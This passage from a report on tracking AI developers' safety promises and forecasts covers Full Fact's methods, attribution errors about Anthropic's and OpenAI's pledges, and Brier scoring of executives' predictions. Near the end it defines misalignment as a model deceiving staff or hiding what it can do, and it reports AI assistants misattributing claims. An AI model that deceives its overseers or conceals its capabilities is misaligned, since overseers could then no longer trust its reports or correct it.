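Partial delivery causes the clearest disagreement. Labour promised a new unit, with 1,000 additional staff, to return people with no right to stay in the UK. According to Full Fact's *What progress has Keir Starmer made on Labour’s ‘first steps for change’?* (2026), the Home Office moved 1,000 staff to this work but decided not to create a separate unit. Full Fact rated the promise "not kept", but under the IPO study's rules it would be partly kept. The second verdict seems fairer, since the staff were probably the more important part of the promise.

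It sometimes helps to split a promise and judge each part separately. Full Fact's *Our Government Tracker’s verdict on whether Labour has broken its manifesto commitments* explains how the charity split one sentence about tax into four promises. After the November 2025 Budget, it rated the general promise on working people's taxes and the National Insurance promise "not kept", and the VAT promise "appears on track". The government maintained that it had kept all its commitments.

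Splitting does not help with the fourth promise, on income tax. The manifesto mentioned only the rates, which the Budget did not change. But the Budget also extended a freeze on tax thresholds, so people will pay more than they otherwise would. Full Fact rated the promise "unclear or disputed". A language model could set out both readings, but choosing between them means deciding what a reasonable voter would have understood the promise to mean.

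Trackers also need a rule for promises that are dropped before their deadline. Full Fact's *Is Labour on track to introduce mandatory digital IDs* (2026) covers a plan to require a new digital ID for right-to-work checks by July 2029. In January 2026 the government decided to accept other forms of digital identification too, and in July the incoming prime minister, Andy Burnham, cancelled the scheme. Full Fact rated the promise "not kept" three years before the deadline. When a government changes a promise instead of cancelling it, Full Fact rates the old version "not kept" and starts a new record for the new version.

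Full Fact's rules would class Anthropic's former promise to pause development as "not kept", and the IPO study's rules would class it as "abandoned". The "abandoned" label is more informative because it distinguishes a company that announced a change from one that quietly failed to deliver. A tracker that uses it should publish the totals for both abandoned and broken promises, or a developer could reduce its count of broken promises by cancelling promises before it breaks them.

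### Why a 90% accurate judge can be mostly wrong about broken promises

Confirmed broken promises were uncommon in both collections. The annotators judged 3.8% of the IPO statements broken or abandoned, and Full Fact had rated six of its 96 promises "not kept" by late 2026. When broken promises are rare, even an accurate judge will wrongly label many promises as broken.

In an invented example, a tracker holds 1,000 promises, and developers have broken 5% of them. A program correctly judges 90% of the broken promises and 90% of the others.

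| | Program says broken | Program says not broken | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actually broken | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Not broken | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

The program flags 140 promises as broken, 45 correctly and 95 wrongly. Its precision on broken promises is 45/140, or 32%, even though it judges 900 of the 1,000 promises correctly. For 90% of its flags to be correct, with the same 45 broken promises found, it could wrongly flag only five of the 950 unbroken promises, which means judging 99.5% of them correctly.

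If two programs of the same quality made their mistakes independently, checking the 140 accusations with the second program would leave about 41 true and 10 false ones. But two programs that read the same passages will often make the same mistake, so the improvement would be smaller.

The result also depends heavily on how many promises are broken. If 30% were broken, the same program would flag 270 promises correctly and 70 wrongly. Nobody knows what share of their promises AI developers break. It could be well above 5% for some commitments, given that ten of sixteen companies failed the Midas Project's strict test of the Seoul promises. A tracker could estimate the share by having people judge a random sample before relying on software for the rest.

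### What people still have to check

The fact-checking charity Full Fact found around 300 promises in Labour's manifesto, and other organisations had warned it that following so many by hand took too much time. JournalismAI's *Full Fact* describes how the charity uses software to search for developments, summarise them and suggest questions readers might have about a promise. An early version treated a county council's hiring of 17 teachers as progress on a national promise. The system's accuracy rose from 50% to 80% during development, which the charity still considered too low for automatic publication. Fact-checkers review everything before publication.

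A person should still write the test for whether each promise was kept. That is hard when the wording is vague, as *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* found it to be in AI developers' documents. In March 2025, Full Fact had the same difficulty with 12 of the 51 promises it was tracking. One was to train "thousands more" midwives, with no baseline given. The charity asks the government to clarify such promises, and a tracker can likewise ask a developer well before the deadline.

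People should also review every verdict of "broken" or "abandoned". In the illustration, that means reviewing 140 records instead of 1,000. At Full Fact, a fact-checker discusses each rating with at least two senior colleagues. Doing that for every promise would take a lot of time, but it is reasonable when the verdict accuses a developer.

Verdicts of "kept" need checking too, especially when they come from a model that gives them as readily as Gemma 4 31B. A developer has good reason to dispute a false accusation but little reason to report that it got credit for a promise it broke. Random checks can easily miss such errors. In the illustration, only five of the 860 promises that the program cleared are broken, so a random sample of 100 would more likely than not contain none of them. Reviewers would do better to check the promises that matter most for safety and those with weak evidence.

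The software can repeat its searches often because they are cheap. With web search, the systems that Yao and colleagues tested cost between $1.23 and $27.33 per 1,000 records, not counting human review. The software can also check quotations and alert reviewers when a deadline passes.

Software that searches the web can't find evidence that isn't public. Full Fact had to submit a Freedom of Information request to learn that the government had given up on the returns unit. Software might have found evidence of the 1,000 staff and concluded that the government had kept its promise. Freedom of information laws generally cover public bodies and not private AI developers, so a tracker has to ask the company, which may not answer.

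## How do statements get tied to the wrong speaker, or made to say too much?

A tracker with good evidence can still reach an unfair verdict if it gets the promise wrong. Attribution means tying a statement to the right speaker, the capacity in which they spoke, the date and the version of the document. Mistakes are easy to make because many people learn of a developer's promise from a news story or forum post and never read the original.

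### Six kinds of attribution error

The simplest mistake is to name the wrong speaker. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of its computing power to a safety problem. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* attributes to Jan Leike, a former OpenAI safety researcher, the claim that the company had not kept this pledge. But the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) quotes a milder post by Leike, "Sometimes we were struggling for compute". The accusation of a broken promise came from six people who spoke to Kahn anonymously. Leike may well have agreed, but a tracker that attributed their accusation to him would make it look better sourced than it was.

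An employee's opinion can be recorded as company policy. In the forum discussion *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, a commenter recalled an Anthropic employee saying "something like" the company wanted to stay near the front of the pack in AI capabilities, but not at the actual front. Anyone who repeats this as Anthropic's policy leaves out that it is a commenter's approximate memory of one employee's view.

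A quotation can also be accurate but out of date. For example, Futurism reported that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise to pause. Quoting the 2023 text as current policy would now be wrong, and so would judging what Anthropic did in 2024 by the 2026 text.

Statements can also lose their conditions. Anthropic wrote in its strategy essay *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that its role could involve "halting AI progress" if AI safety turned out to be close to unsolvable. Dropping the "if" and the "could" turns this into a promise to halt AI progress. Critics do have a fair point about the passage, because Anthropic added that people should act as though they may be in that situation until they have sufficient evidence that they aren't. A tracker should record both sentences.

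Paraphrases tend to become stronger claims as people repeat them. One investor believed that Anthropic had committed not to "meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". In the forum discussion *Anthropic AI made the right call*, a newcomer asked whether the company really "had committed never to advance the state of the art of AI research". The newcomer's version omits "meaningfully" and covers all research instead of product launches.

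Finally, a tracker may attribute a promise to one signatory when several made it together. In the Office of Senator Brian Schatz's *Letter to OpenAI* (2024), five US senators ask how OpenAI plans to meet its commitments to the Biden administration. The question is fair because OpenAI signed the commitments, and the senators mention the other companies earlier in the letter. But no company can share safety information with its rivals if they won't take part. A tracker should list every signatory in the record of a joint commitment and judge each on the part it controls.

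### Did Anthropic promise not to advance the frontier?

Many people who follow AI safety have believed that Anthropic promised not to advance the capability frontier, meaning the best that any AI model can do. For example, ControlAI's page of executives' statements contrasts such a promise with the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The closest published text seems to be a sentence in *Core views on AI safety*, from March 2023. Anthropic explained there that it generally doesn't publish its research on making models more capable "because we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". The sentence explains a publishing policy and doesn't mention releasing models.

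On releases, Anthropic wrote that it aimed to be "thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities". It had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, kept it for safety research, and begun deploying it once the gap between Claude and the best public models was smaller. Readers could reasonably infer that Anthropic preferred to let others go first, but the company didn't promise to keep doing so. In the same essay, it said it planned to make "externally legible commitments" about when it would develop more capable models, which suggests it didn't regard the essay as a list of commitments.

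The stronger version comes from private conversations. The forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* says that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the investor Dustin Moskovitz the impression that Anthropic had committed not to meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch, and that the writer Gwern had the same impression. The post says this fitted the company's general attitude around 2022, but calls it "not a hard public commitment". A commenter on *Anthropic release Claude 3, claims greater than GPT-4* also knew of no public statement, and thought the belief had spread through word of mouth and some vague remarks by Amodei.

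Nobody seems to have published Amodei's exact words. He may have made a promise or described a strategy that his listeners took for one. In *Anthropic AI made the right call*, an Anthropic employee attributed the belief that he had made a promise to "an honest miscommunication coupled to a game of telephone". The employee wrote that colleagues had talked about timing releases carefully, but as general thoughts about strategy. The employee joined only in 2023, though they had often talked to senior staff before that. Another participant, who had asked more people about it, offered to bet against this explanation.

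The dispute became public in March 2024, when Anthropic announced Claude 3 Opus, describing the model as "leading the frontier of general intelligence". Some participants thought the announcement was enough to show a breach, since a company should answer for its public statements. Others discounted it as ordinary marketing and weren't sure that Opus had advanced the frontier by much.

Anthropic does not seem to have clarified what Amodei told investors. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out three months later, a post about the release still called on the company to do so. Anthropic's later statements about pausing don't settle the matter. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the 2026 policy's argument that, if one developer paused alone, those "with the weakest protections would set the pace". That explains why Anthropic no longer promises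 to stop, but it doesn't show whether the company once promised to stay behind other developers.

A tracker could keep three separate records:

| Statement | Speaker and capacity | How to record it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic generally doesn't publish capabilities research | Anthropic, in an essay of March 2023 | A claim about publishing, which a model release does not make false |
| Anthropic would not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch | Amodei, as an investor understood him in private | A reported commitment without exact words; verdict undetermined |
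| Claude 3 Opus leads the frontier | Anthropic, in a product announcement of March 2024 | A claim, and evidence of a breach if Amodei did make the commitment |

### What did OpenAI promise with its 20%?

OpenAI's pledge is easier to examine because the original is public. On 5 July 2023 the company announced a Superalignment team, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) states the pledge twice, in different words. The company first wrote that it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it wrote that it was dedicating the same share "over the next four years to solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", and added that it expected many teams to contribute.

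The words "secured to date" limit the pledge to compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If its total compute later grew tenfold, 20% of the original amount would be 2% of the new total.

The timing is also unclear. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned how OpenAI would calculate the 20%, and suggested three possibilities. The table shows what each would mean if OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute a year by July 2023. The split in the last row is one example of what the source described.

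| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% each year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% each year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 1% or 2% at first, then the bulk | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 20 |

If the team received two units in the first year, OpenAI would be on schedule under the last reading but would have delivered only a tenth of what the first reading requires.

The two wordings also leave it unclear who would get the compute. "This effort" directly follows the mention of the new team, so readers may naturally think the compute was for that team. In the longer version, the compute is promised for a research problem that several teams would work on.

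Most of these details soon disappeared. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #14* described the team as "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute", and Shapira, in *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*, also described it as receiving 20% of the company's compute. The South China Morning Post kept the word "secured" but dropped "to date", so the figure could include compute that OpenAI had yet to buy. Even Leike shortened it, tweeting that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). A year later, the senators asked whether OpenAI would honour its commitment of "20 percent of its computing resources", although their footnote cited the original announcement.

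OpenAI itself then misstated the pledge. In a summer 2024 post reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*, chief executive Sam Altman wrote that "as we said last july" the company would give "at least 20% of the computing resources" to safety work throughout OpenAI. This makes the promise bigger by dropping the limit to compute already secured, but easier to keep by extending the purpose from superintelligence to safety in general. In the 2023 announcement, OpenAI had described the new team's work as additional to its existing work on the safety of models like ChatGPT.

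BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the senators that the company would continue to uphold its promise. Windows Central's *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI* changed Altman's "at least 20%" to "up to 20%", turning a minimum into a maximum. A tracker should record Altman's version as a new commitment and leave the 2023 record unchanged.

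The evidence on whether OpenAI delivered the compute comes mostly from anonymous sources but is fairly consistent. All six of Kahn's sources said that the team never received anything close to 20% of the compute secured by July 2023, and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. They disagreed about whether the problems existed from the start or worsened after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024 and did not respond to Kahn's questions. In April 2026 Tech Brew, summarising a New Yorker investigation, put the team's share at about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. Tech Brew does not specify whether this is a share of the July 2023 compute or of a later, larger total.

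If OpenAI promised the compute to the Superalignment team, it almost certainly broke the promise, because the team no longer exists. If it promised the compute for work on the problem in general, it has until July 2027 and can count other teams' work. The second reading fits the longer wording better, so the fairest verdict for now is "undetermined", with a note that OpenAI gave its main team working on the problem far less compute than most readers would have expected.

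### How often do AI systems misattribute statements?

People introduced all of these errors themselves, and a tracker that uses language models to find and summarise statements will add some more.

Search Engine Journal's *AI Assistants Show Significant Issues In 45% Of News Answers* describes a large 2025 test of attribution in news. In it, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed 2,709 answers, in 14 languages, from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common cause, with significant problems in 31% of answers, including some that attributed an incorrect claim to a broadcaster that hadn't made it. DW, a German broadcaster that took part, reports major factual errors in 20% of answers.

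Results varied widely between assistants. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while each of the other three had them in under 25%. Those three averaged about 17% if all four gave equal numbers of answers. These results are for free products from 2025, and current ones may do better. The EBU (2025) was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

Newer systems do well on individual statements when they are given the right documents. Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, had four AI agents write 1,440 memos about 30 companies over 12 quarters, using only official documents the researchers supplied. Software split the memos into 77,272 claims and checked each against the same documents. For each agent, the documents directly contradicted between 1.17% and 1.77% of the claims, but 37% to 41%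 of the memos contained at least one such claim.

The second figure is much higher because a memo contains so many claims. If each of *n* claims has the same independent probability *p* of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, made about 50 claims per memo and got 1.28% wrong. The formula predicts errors in 47% of its memos, and 41% had one. For Codex, running GPT-5.5, the formula predicts 68%, but only 37% of memos had an error, because its errors were clustered, with about three in each affected memo. A tracker's page on one developer might easily contain 50 statements, so even a 1% error rate would leave many pages with a mistake.

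Codex also wrongly reported 132 times that a company had not disclosed something. In three sections of a memo on Home Depot, it listed comparable sales growth as "not disclosed", although the earnings release gave an increase of 0.8%. Such errors would be especially damaging in a tracker of AI developers, because many of their commitments are promises to publish something.

The true error rates are probably higher than these figures suggest. Luo and colleagues counted a claim as wrong only if the documents directly contradicted it, and their software fully verified just 37% to 47% of the claims. Claims about events after the reporting period were often labeled unverified instead of wrong. The researchers also checked a sample of the "verified" labels by hand, but the paper has placeholders where the results should be.

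### What each safeguard catches

No single safeguard catches all six kinds of error:

| Safeguard | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Archived copy | Later edits and deletions | Private conversations; pages that nobody saved in time |
| Exact quotation matching | Invented or altered words, such as "up to" for "at least" | Accurate quotations without their context |
| Field for capacity | An employee's opinion recorded as policy | Doubt about whether an executive was making a promise |
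| Matching of company, period and version | The wrong signatory; an old promise quoted as current | Conditions left out of a quotation from the right document |
| Right of reply | Missing context; evidence that only the company has | Mistakes that favour the company |
| Public corrections | Errors that readers notice after publication | Copies of the error on other sites |

Like the quotation check in the IPO pipeline, exact matching can't show whether a tracker has used a real quotation fairly. The words "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress" would pass the check even on a page about model releases. A tracker should therefore store the whole paragraph around a quotation and have a person read it. The saved copy also has to be the developer's own text, because "up to 20%" would match a saved copy of the Windows Central article whether or not the developer used those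 words.

The software that Luo and colleagues used is a good model for matching. Before it uses a piece of evidence, it checks that the evidence concerns the same company, period, definition and version of the source. If any of these differ, it doesn't treat the difference as a contradiction. Human reviewers agreed with 188 of the 200 contradictions they checked. Most of the disagreements concerned the reporting period, the definition of a measure, or evidence that was relevant but not strong enough.

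A right of reply works best soon after a promise is made. In July 2023, a tracker could have asked OpenAI what the 20% was a share of, which teams would get it and how much they would get each year. If the company hadn't answered, that would have been worth recording, though not as an admission. An answer is a new claim and needs its own entry, because a company may describe an old promise inaccurately, as Altman did.

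A correction should show the old entry, the new one and the date of the change, so that people who copied the mistake can find out about it. The people who run the tracker should also write to anyone they know has repeated the error.

A false accusation is unfair to the developer and damages the tracker's credibility. In *Anthropic AI made the right call*, a commenter warned that exaggerated criticism makes it easy for even a dishonest organisation to argue away serious complaints. If a tracker accuses Anthropic of breaking a published promise to stay behind the frontier, the company can truthfully reply that it published no such promise, and avoid discussing what Amodei told investors. A false accusation may also lead to a legal dispute that a small nonprofit would struggle to pay for, and the developer may stop answering the tracker's questions. A tracker is safer publishing a narrower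 claim that the evidence supports, for example that six people told Fortune the Superalignment team never got close to 20% of the compute.

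## How are executives' timelines and forecasts checked?

A wrong forecast is a reason to trust the forecaster's next one a little less, but it is an error rather than a broken promise, so the verdicts used for promises don't fit it. Inhumain's *AI Prediction Scorecard*, published on an anonymous website, uses more suitable verdicts: correct, partially correct, wrong, pending and unfalsifiable (too vague to evaluate).

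Developers can also influence the outcomes they forecast. Anthropic could raise the share of its code that Claude writes by telling its engineers to use Claude more. If OpenAI missed a research target because it slowed down for safety, a tracker that recorded only the miss would make a cautious decision look like poor judgment.

### What makes a forecast scorable

To be scored, a forecast needs an event, a date, a measure and a judge, all fixed before anyone knows the outcome. Inhumain requires each entry to have a named speaker, a verifiable claim and an explicit or strongly implied deadline. Most arguments over executives' forecasts are about how to measure the result and who should judge it.

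If the forecaster also gives a probability, the Brier score measures how far off it was:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst scores 1, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. A forecaster's overall score is the average across all their forecasts.

Two people made numerical forecasts of whether AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. *2025 in AI predictions*, by the LessWrong user jessicata, lists Aidan McLau's forecast. The writer Todd (2026) reports his own in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI system's solution to a Millennium Prize problem, with a computer-checked proof.

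| Forecaster | Probability and deadline | Happened in time? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| McLau | 60%, during 2025 | No | (0.60 − 0)² = 0.36 |
| Todd | 7%, by December 2027 | Yes | (0.07 − 1)² = 0.86 |

McLau has the better score, but McLau and Todd had different deadlines. Todd gave 7% for the period to the end of 2027, so could not consistently have given more than 7% for 2025 alone, and would have scored at most 0.005 on McLau's question. The forecasting company Good Judgment raises a similar objection to ForecastBench, a ranking that compares AI systems with expert human forecasters who answered different questions. ForecastBench adjusts its Brier scores for question difficulty. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* calls this a serious attempt but says it still relies partly on extrapolation. Executives would be even harder to compare, because each chooses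 what to forecast.

Executives also rarely state probabilities. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is a partial exception. In March 2025 he was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident that AI would match Nobel Prize winners across many fields in two, three or "maybe four" years, according to the transcript in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. A scorer wouldn't know which of those years to use as the deadline. In early 2026 he told the interviewer Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that he was 90% confident of AI reaching roughly this level within ten years. That forecast has a probability and a deadline, but nobody can mark it wrong until the mid-2030s.

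### Amodei's forecast about code

When the host asked about jobs in the March 2025 conversation, Amodei said he expected to reach a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months. He added that in twelve months we "may be" in a world where AI writes essentially all of the code, though programmers would still have to specify the design. The first forecast was due by September 2025. The word "may" makes the second almost impossible to prove wrong, but people often leave it out when they repeat the forecast.

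Amodei didn't specify whose code he meant or how to count it. The Information took him to mean all code and asked Anthropic's own chatbot to grade the forecast. Claude gave it an F, citing industry surveys, which is a fun exercise but not strong evidence. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* looked only at Anthropic, which it considered the charitable reading. The AI safety group drew on Amodei's interviews and private conversations with Anthropic employees. By October 2025, the verdict depended heavily on the reading:

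| Reading | Estimated share written by AI | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| All code, at every company | About 40%, or 20% to 25% of code that reaches production | Wrong |
| Code merged into Anthropic's shared codebase | About 50% | Wrong |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts that run once | Probably closer to 90% than to 50% | Unclear |
| Merged code on some Anthropic teams | Around 90% on a minority of teams | Correct |

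Merged code at Anthropic is probably the fairest test of Amodei's forecast, because it excludes throwaway scripts but still favours him by leaving out slower companies. The forecast was wrong on that test, and jessicata also judged it false "in the relevant sense", but rejected lines of code as a measure. One commenter replied that lines are a fairly natural way to measure an amount of code.

Amodei has judged his forecast more favorably. In September 2025 he said Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code. He later told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether he meant all of its code, Amodei said it was true of many teams, but not uniformly. Redwood Research was more concerned about this exchange than about the original error, because journalists understandably reported his first answer.

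In early 2026 he told Patel that it "happened, at least at some places", including Anthropic. By then he had changed "the code" to "the lines of code", which he called a very weak criterion. He also said he had made the forecast eight or nine months earlier, but it had been at least ten. Using the date from that interview would move the deadline from September to near the end of 2025.

Later figures are higher. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said in January 2026 that AI wrote 100% of his code. But he is a single, unusually enthusiastic engineer. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says AI wrote more than 80% of the code merged across the company as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Fourteen months after the forecast, the official figure was still not clearly 90%. A tracker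 should record both that Amodei correctly predicted an extremely fast rise and that he was wrong about how soon the share would reach 90%.

A Brier score requires a probability, which Amodei did not give with his forecast. Redwood Research assumed that his best guess was the middle of his range, 4.5 months, and inferred a probability of about 65% by six months. That would score 0.65², or 0.42, which is worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would score. But the score depends partly on Redwood's guess about what Amodei believed.

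Anthropic made a much larger forecast in March 2025, when it told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tried to make this forecast checkable. The wording needs clarifying. One of jessicata's commenters pointed out that Anthropic describes tasks lasting hours, days or weeks, whereas discoveries that win Nobel Prizes take years. An AI could therefore meet the description without making such a discovery.

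### OpenAI's research intern

Altman said in a livestream on 28 October 2025 that OpenAI aimed to have a research intern by September 2026 and an automated researcher by 2028, according to Bellan (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028*. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, described the automated researcher as an AI that can handle entire research projects autonomously.

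OpenAI doesn't seem to have published criteria for judging whether it had built its AI research intern. *OpenAI's Path to Autonomous AI Researchers*, published by the technology company S5 Labs in March 2026, described the intern as "capable of independently tackling specific research problems end-to-end". When OpenAI declared the goal met in September, it defined the intern as a system that works on well-defined tasks "under human direction". S5 Labs may have overstated the goal, so the difference doesn't prove that OpenAI made it easier. A definition from October 2025 would have shown whether it did.

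As Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) pointed out, OpenAI set the goal, defined it, took the measurements and graded the result. The evidence in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) includes how often agents succeeded at tasks researchers gave them. OpenAI used another AI agent to judge success and excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. Over six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

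In November the company published more figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the share of delegated tasks that agents finished without anyone stepping in:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

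A month after OpenAI declared the goal met, its agents failed to finish about two thirds of the longer tasks on their own. This is compatible with the announcement, because the definition allows for human direction and sets no minimum success rate. The definition is loose enough that a system that completed one multi-day task in ten, with help, could arguably count as an intern. The improvement since March is large, but researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so some of it may come from choosing tasks that suit the agents.

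An outside judge would help. METR assessed Anthropic's progress in November 2026 and found that its models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. But The Rundown AI reports that Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't fully check that judgment either.

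There is still time to agree on a test for OpenAI's automated researcher, due in March 2028. A tracker could ask the company now which tasks the system must complete, how often, with how much help, and who will decide. The tracker should also record the reason if OpenAI misses the date, because a miss could be good news if the company chose to slow down. On the weekend that OpenAI announced its intern, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

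### Musk's dated predictions

For years, critics have listed Elon Musk's missed dates, especially those from his almost annual forecasts that Tesla's cars would soon drive themselves. His AI forecasts also tend to be for the following year. The table draws on jessicata's list and two pages from the anonymous site Intelligibberish, *The Prediction Reckoning* (2026) and *AI Prediction Scorecard*. AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means AI that can do almost any mental task a person can.

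| Musk's forecast | Made | Due | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will "probably be smarter than any single human" | 2024 | End of 2025 | Mostly false, according to jessicata |
| AGI "next year" | May 2024 | End of 2025 | Wrong under most definitions |
| Digital superintelligence, if not this year then "next year for sure" | 2025 | End of 2026 | Pending in early December 2026 |
| 10% chance that xAI's Grok 5 model reaches AGI | October 2025 | Grok 5's release | Undecided when the site checked in 2026, because Grok 5 had not been released |

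Trackers need to record each predicted date separately. If a new forecast replaces the old one, a person who always says "next year" will never be recorded as wrong.

Musk defined digital superintelligence as "smarter than any human at anything". He presumably meant at everything, since chess programs already beat any human at one thing. The 10% forecast is the only one with a number, and it is far more modest than the others. If Grok 5 falls short, that forecast would get an excellent Brier score of 0.01, so a scorecard shouldn't count it as a failure. The "for sure" forecast, if read as 99%, would get a much worse score of 0.98 should superintelligence not arrive in time.

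Lists like these are useful for finding forecasts but not for judging whether they came true. The first Intelligibberish page, from February 2026, dates Amodei's March 2025 forecast to "six months ago", though it was about eleven months old by then. A tracker should check the original recording or transcript and apply the same attribution safeguards it uses for promises.

Systematic records of executives' forecasts are rare. The AI Prophecy Index (2025) gives sources for each forecast, but it features researchers and writers, such as Carl Shulman and Leopold Aschenbrenner, with 22 forecasts each. jessicata has reviewed predictions every year since 2023, using what she calls a convenience sample, which includes a few executives. One commenter suggested using software to collect the forecasts of about 100 prominent people in AI and report how often each person's forecasts were too fast or too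 slow, but nobody seems to have done this for executives.

### Todd's review of 18 months of forecasts

In October 2026, Todd published the broadest recent comparison of forecasts with what had happened over 18 months. It covered forecasts by AI researchers, the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events). Todd also included his own forecasts, some from a March 2025 article and others from LEAP, a forecasting panel he joined that August.

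| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
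| AI solves a major open maths problem | Median AI researcher: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd concluded that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. He found that company leaders were mostly the only group that was too optimistic, and only slightly. His rule of thumb is that what leaders expected in six months took six to 18 months. Amodei's coding forecast fits this rule reasonably well, since 18 months from March 2025 is September 2026 and Anthropic had passed 80% by May 2026.

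"Slightly" understates the delay, though, if things can take three times as long as leaders expect, or 18 months instead of six. The difference matters little for a six-month forecast, but OpenAI set its March 2028 goal 29 months ahead, and tripling that would move the date to early 2033. Todd didn't propose applying the rule to forecasts this long, and there is little evidence on whether they slip by the same factor.

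The timing of the review also favours Todd's main conclusion. In October 2026, a forecast for the end of the year could already have proved too low, but one that looked too high could still come true. For example, Todd thought his own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may be too optimistic, but its deadline had not passed.

The forecasts are also not independent of each other. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue. It did, so people who had expected a slowdown were wrong about many measures at once. Most of these measures are test scores and revenue, which rose quickly. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on jobs and economic growth by now.

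Other reviews reached different conclusions because they covered other people and an earlier deadline. jessicata found that forecasts about 2025 mostly overestimated progress, but noted that people who make striking short-term predictions tend to expect AI to be impressive. Executives' best-known forecasts are probably skewed in the same way, since journalists are more likely to repeat "next year" than "I don't know". Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* used a survey, which avoids much of this problem, and found that the median forecasts were mostly about right. Respondents expected a FrontierMath score of 40% by the end of 2025, and the actual score was 40.7%, rising to 94% nine months later.

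## What happens when a tracker reports a broken promise?

A developer that breaks a safety promise can now be fined, at least in California. Between August 2025 and September 2026, the Midas Project identified four model releases that it thought breached the developer's own safety framework. Two were by OpenAI, one by xAI and one by Google. Each company argued that it had done nothing wrong, and no regulator seems to have ruled on any of the four cases.

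### OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026. In the system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, the company described this as its first launch with a "High" rating for cybersecurity, "activating the associated safeguards". OpenAI applied the rating without definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for several safeguards when a model is rated High, including one against misalignment. Misalignment means a model acting against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving staff or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without this safeguard. Part of the evidence came from OpenAI's own system card. Gallagher points out that on page 29, the company acknowledges that its measures may not appear to meet the framework's standard.

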